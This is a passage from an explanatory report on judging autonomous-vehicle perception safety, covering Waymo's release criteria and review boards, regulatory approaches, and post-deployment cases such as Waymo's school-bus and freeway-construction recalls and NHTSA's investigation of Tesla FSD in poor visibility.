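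The other criteria measure how perception errors affect driving. A system that detects pedestrians too late should do worse in collision avoidance tests, and one that often brakes for objects that aren't there should have more improper stops and slowings. Waymo measures these stops and slowings in several ways, including how much they delay other vehicles, whether they happen near high-speed routes and how much they are likely to add to the collision rate. These criteria are closer to what matters on the road than a count of false detections, but they can't reveal perception errors that have so far been harmless.

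The collision avoidance criterion also allows individual failures. Waymo scores its system in each scenario as better than, equal to or worse than the reference driver, then combines the scores within groups of similar scenarios. A release can therefore pass even if the system has a collision that the reference driver would have avoided. The separate assessment of severe scenarios may catch such a collision, but Favarò and colleagues don't say that finding one would automatically block a release.

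Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets for the criteria because, they say, industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use and only then on minimum values. That order is reasonable for an industry standard, but Waymo already uses internal targets to approve its releases. Without seeing those targets, an outsider can learn what Waymo measures but can't check whether a release passed. Favarò and colleagues refer readers to other papers on how Waymo sets some of them.

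### When the criteria disagree

A new perception model that detects more pedestrians but also reports more objects that aren't there would do better in collision avoidance and worse in impeded progress. Waymo has no formula for weighing one against the other, and Favarò and colleagues say that it is not currently possible to combine all the risks into a single number. No criterion formally takes priority, though a single event has been enough to block a release in the past.

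People settle the disagreement in three steps. Each method's owner recommends a target and reports how the release performed. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board, which also approves the targets before each evaluation starts, then makes the decision.

The board can approve a release with restrictions. It can exclude dense fog, introduce the release gradually, limit the fleet's total mileage or allow fewer miles in a city where the weather is less predictable. In the invented example, it might keep the new model off fast roads, where a phantom stop is most dangerous.

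A mileage limit reduces the total harm a bad release can do. If the rate of serious crashes could be as high as one per million miles, limiting the first phase to 100,000 miles keeps the expected number of such crashes to at most 0.1. But the limit doesn't make any single mile safer, so a pedestrian who meets one of these cars faces the same risk as under a full release.

If a release fails one target, the board can still approve it by judging that the other results make up for the failure. That may be sensible, but the board needs to record its reasons so that others can later tell whether it judged the release carefully or just chose the convenient answer.

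### UL 4600 and Aurora's framework

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, covers far more than AMLAS because it applies to the whole vehicle and its operation. It also calls for an independent assessment of the safety case. It sets no pass marks for perception, so the developer must still justify a tolerable miss rate. Singh (2021), in *Simulation Driven Design and Test*, notes that the standard gives guidance on the safety of trained perception models but relies on a sound method for writing their requirements.

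Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has published an outline of its safety case. The main claim is that the vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and the outline divides this into claims that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. The outline shows which arguments Aurora intends to make, and Waymo's guidelines explain how a company turns its evidence into a decision. A reviewer would need both, along with the test results and targets.

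### Who checks the claim

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles before they go on sale, though it can investigate defects later and seek a recall. Some states, including California, require a permit for driverless operation. Federal rules don't set a minimum performance level for perception models, so the developer makes the main judgement before release.

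In Europe, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (2022) reports that Honda and Mercedes had obtained regulatory approval for automated lane-keeping systems, which depend on perception. Under the EU regulation for driverless cars, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, so the authority may be checking the car against limits that the manufacturer chose.

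Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, propose that a regulator set the limits. They would test the whole system in simulation and combine two kinds of rule. Some rules would be absolute, such as failing any system whose car collides when everyone else is behaving reasonably, however well it does in other tests. Others would limit how often bad outcomes occur, since even a good driver can't avoid every collision that someone else causes. These limits apply to each kind of scenario separately, so the total risk also depends on how many kinds the regulator defines.

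Myers and Saigol reject requiring a system to match a reference driver in every scenario, because the regulator would have to develop and verify its own driving algorithm, and companies might have to copy that algorithm's decisions to pass. Their criteria, like Waymo's, apply to the car's behavior, not its perception model's output.

An independent audit can supplement either system of regulation. The auditor can check whether the developer followed its process and whether the evidence supports each claim, but usually depends on the developer's data, so it helps if outsiders also run the tests. For SMIRK, engineers from a company that had not developed the model carried out the verification, although both companies belonged to the same project. Borg and colleagues report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability. The project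 therefore removed most of the record of who had contributed what, which makes it harder for readers to judge how independent the checks were.

### Developers grading themselves

A developer that chooses the criteria, sets the targets and grades the results could set them up so that its own software passes. Developers have a commercial interest in releasing software, and most of these choices, such as what counts as a false detection, are too technical for the public to notice.

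Waymo's safeguards address part of this objection. The company fixes or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them after a disappointing result. Safety experts who didn't develop or run the evaluation methods write the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. Data from cars in service then show whether the predictions were right. A developer can also reasonably argue that it understands its system better than any regulator does, and that there are no agreed benchmarks to adopt.

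But these reviewers all work for Waymo, and a target set in advance can still be too lax. The strongest outside evidence is the fleet's crash record, which Teoh and colleagues checked independently. That record took millions of miles to collect, so a new company won't have one like it for its first release.

SMIRK's safety case is a good argument for openness. Its developers also set and graded their own criteria, but they published the requirements next to the detailed results, so any reader can find the mismatch between 1% and 3% and see how the filter handled the construction worker. Only the company and its chosen reviewers could find similar errors in a confidential safety case. Companies could reduce this problem without publishing their software by giving an outside assessor their targets, results and raw test data.

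### Questions for a reviewer

No list of questions can cover every system. According to Singh, an industry white paper that recommended checklists for specifying perception tasks conceded that they go out of date easily. A reviewer can still learn a lot about a perception claim by asking:

- How did the developer derive each limit on misses and false detections from an acceptable level of harm?
- What counts as a miss or a false detection, and which objects and distances did the test leave out?
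- Who chose the confidence threshold, on which data, and did they fix it before the final test?
- How many independent recordings are there for each condition, and how high could the true error rate still be?
- How long do runs of consecutive errors last?
- Which people, objects and conditions have the worst results after all filters, and do those results meet the limits too?
- How many correct detections does each filter discard, and does the car become more or less cautious when it meets something unfamiliar?
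- Do the limits in the test report match those in the written requirements?
- Did the developer test the exact version that will run in the car?
- Has anyone examined the components that the developer classed as irrelevant to safety? *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues that such components can still cause hazards when they contain AI, particularly in perception.
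- Who can refuse the release, and has that person or body seen the results that went badly?

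## Revising the judgement after deployment

Approving a release involves predicting how the cars will behave on the road. Once they are in service, the developer and the regulator have to notice where the prediction was wrong and decide whether the cars may keep driving while engineers look for the cause.

### Where the warnings come from

Waymo monitors its own fleet. Its Field Safety Committee reviews worrying events and can order an urgent software change or restrict where the cars drive, and its Safety Board decides on recalls. Outside evidence comes from the reports of certain crashes that operators must file with NHTSA, from police citations, and from complaints and published videos by passengers, schools and bystanders.

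Each source covers only some failures. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened the investigation of the Santa Monica collision in response to a crash report. But when a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, there is no crash to report. NHTSA learned of the first such case from the news.

A finding should reopen an approval if it contradicts something the safety case relies on, whether or not anyone was hurt. Clear examples include a failure that recurs after the developer has declared it fixed, a traffic violation that becomes more common after a software release, and a car that keeps driving in conditions it was supposed to recognise as too difficult.

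Refuting a safety claim takes far fewer events than supporting one. Suppose a safety case predicts that the whole fleet will illegally pass one school bus a year. The chance of two or more violations in a given four-week period would be about 0.3%, so two in that time are enough to cast doubt on the prediction. A monitor who applied this rule to every four-week period would raise a false alarm in fewer than 4% of years.

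### The school buses

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. A local television station broadcast a video of the incident, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

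Software that Waymo had deployed across its driverless fleet caused the Atlanta incident, although Tekedra Mawakana, the company's co-chief executive, called it an "edge case", Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars are designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

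Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of buses its cars passed. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and the company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had begun documenting violations by Waymo's cars, and it eventually reported 19 since the start of the school year. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district wrote that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended". The district asked the company to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according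 to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025).

Waymo declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 2 December its Safety Board reviewed the problem, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall. The recall report, filed on 10 December, covers 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall did not change how they drove. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told KSAT he believed the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

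There was already some evidence that the problem persisted. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus* reports that Austin issued a 20th citation after Waymo said it had fixed the software.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the next well-documented case, which happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. While it waited, three human drivers passed the bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed before the assistant answered "No" and the Waymo car drove on. The car behind it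 followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

Austin reported another violation two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB is also investigating a violation from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query investigates whether a recall fixed the defect. The agency opened this one because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*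 (2026), a Reuters report.

The absence of citations between the end of March and the query suggests that the cars have improved. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the original fault within about seven weeks in autumn 2025. At that rate, the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the query would have produced about 34. But a citation requires somebody to record the violation and pursue it, and the first event Waymo linked to the fault didn't lead to one. The absence of citations therefore doesn't prove that the cars now stop for every bus.

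### Detection, planning and human error

In the autumn 2025 cases, a lower miss rate for school buses would not have helped. The perception model seems to have detected the bus, since the cars stopped or slowed for it. Waymo says the mistake came later, when the software predicted what other vehicles would do and planned its response.

The fault may not explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, but the districts in Austin and Atlanta had counted 26 violations by 5 December. Some of the rest may have had the same cause without leading to a citation, and others may have had a different cause that the update didn't address.

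On 12 January the remote assistant made an error. Perception may have contributed, because the car needed to query the assistant about lights and stop arms that were in view in clear daylight. The design also contributed, because one wrong answer was enough to make the car leave. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and NHTSA's query is meant to find what caused the other incidents that occurred after the fix.

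Waymo noted in its recall report that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. That reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a child walking around the front of a bus can be hidden from the car's sensors until the last moment. The law requires drivers to stop so that the child's safety doesn't depend on how fast a driver reacts.

### Why the average stayed good

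The fleet drove about 14 million miles in the seven weeks covered by the 12 citations. At its usual rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it would have had about ten such crashes in that time. If one of the 12 encounters had also injured a child, the rate for those weeks would have risen to 0.74, still 80% below the human benchmark. If all 12 had injured someone, the rate would still have been about 60% below the benchmark.

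The overall rate stays low because stopped school buses are a tiny part of driving. To judge this behaviour, a reviewer needs the number of violations per stopped bus the cars encounter. If the cars encountered 1,000 stopped buses a week and passed 2% of them illegally, they would commit 20 violations a week.

Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stand down or keep operating once it has proof that its cars break traffic rules. Waymo hasn't published such criteria for school buses. Under the district's request, it would have suspended service in Austin for about eight hours each school day. Koopman points out that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Either measure would have protected the students while Waymo found out whether the update worked, without taking the cars off the road at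 other times.

### Closed freeways

Waymo was quicker to restrict its cars when they began driving into roadworks on freeways. It had opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. Baron reports that Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo software engineering director, said at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways.

Waymo also filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which lists 13 events. One car in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and its Safety Board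 decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

Waymo says that in the May events the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway (a planning error), didn't recognise the construction zone (a perception error), or both. It doesn't say in the recall report how much each contributed. The update addresses both possible errors by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority, and making the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one.

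On 17 June NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) still described the remedy as under development. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

More than four months later, on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The dates are from Potter (2026), *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

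On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the DMV's statement, which called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered active construction zones. The DMV said the latest incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrective measures. The ban stays in force until Waymo shows that its fixes work and that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

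Waymo confirmed the restriction and said the Route 101 encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* reports that it also suspended freeway driving in its other US markets. Its cars still drive on surface streets. The DMV imposed the ban even though Waymo's average safety record was good. Its crash rate per million miles was falling at the time, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

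The four months without a publicly known incursion after the June update were weak evidence that the update had worked. The first event in the recall report came about five months after the freeway service opened, so the old software could also have gone four months without one. Waymo would need about 3,000 independent closures without an incursion to show with 95% confidence, using the zero-failure bound, that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000. Seven cars that meet the same row of cones count as little more than one independent closure.

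Waymo's May 2026 recall over flooded roads is easier to classify. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on faster roads the car may slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross. NHTSA says Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps as an interim remedy.

| Waymo case | Did the car detect the problem? | What happened next |
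|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes, it stopped or slowed for the bus | It wrongly concluded that it was in the way |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | In part, as it stopped but asked about the signals | A remote assistant gave the wrong answer |
| Phoenix freeways, April 2026 | No, it did not recognise the closure signs | It drove into the closure |
| Bay Area freeways, May 2026 | Unclear | It drove between the cones |
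| Flooded roads, 2026 | Yes | It slowed but did not always stop |

### Tesla and degraded vision

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

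On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million cars, separate from the one into unexpected braking (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). The agency cited four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including a crash that killed a pedestrian.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it examines a suspected defect in more depth. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, including the fatal one, and lists six more recent incidents to examine. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each,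 FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A warning has to come early to be useful. At 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 m to stop. To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle, the driver needs the warning at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach it, and earlier if they have been looking away.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

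Tesla has been more confident in public. On an earnings call in April 2025, it described a "direct photon-counting" method, and according to NHTSA, it said the method eliminates the degradation caused by glare. It has also posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", though it states in small print on its website that the driver must actively supervise.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla whether such statements match what the system can do. It also asks for test results in fog, smoke and glare, monthly mileage with FSD switched on, and internal material about a document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla has to state for each relevant update whether it intends to file a recall and, if not, why. Its answers were due on 12 August.

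In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* said the engineering analysis was still active. It also reported that on 13 October a Tesla had driven through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, but a visual warning would not help a sleeping driver.

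### Thresholds, benchmarks and limits in service

The Austin car abstained when it was unsure, as a confidence rule would recommend, and still passed the bus. Suppose it had put the probability of active signals at 90%, and that remote assistants are wrong 5% of the time. After a "No", the probability falls to

0.9 × 0.05/(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%

These figures are invented, but if there is a one-in-three chance that children are crossing, the car should keep waiting or ask someone else. The car therefore also needs a confidence threshold for the answers it gets when it asks for help.

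Tesla's problem is different, because a vehicle that the cameras never detect has no confidence score. A system that judges the quality of the whole image could warn the driver in such cases, but it needs its own threshold. Suppose the cameras are badly impaired in one minute out of 1,000, and the system detects 95% of those minutes but gives a false warning in 1% of the others. The driver would get more than ten false warnings for every real one. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the confidence value that triggers each alert, and for counts of correct and false results.

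School buses are an awkward case for the human benchmark because many people drive past stopped ones too. Five human drivers passed the bus in Austin on 12 January. Peña's claim that Waymo's cars do better than people could therefore be true even though the cars kept breaking the law. If human drivers illegally passed one stopped bus in 50 and Waymo's cars passed one in 500, a Waymo fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a week would still pass two. The more suitable standard for a rule that protects children is a careful and competent driver, who passes none.

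The limit on false detections is meant to prevent unnecessary braking and stopping, and the feature behind the 2025 violations had a similar purpose. It kept Waymo's cars from blocking buses, but after the August release it also made them leave when they should have waited. A developer who reduces unnecessary stops therefore has to check that the car still stops in each situation where stopping is compulsory, testing each one separately.

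NHTSA is asking Tesla about the same trade-off. In its letter, the agency requests details of every FSD update since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, including any increase in misses. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A subtler alert makes false alarms less annoying but real warnings easier to overlook.
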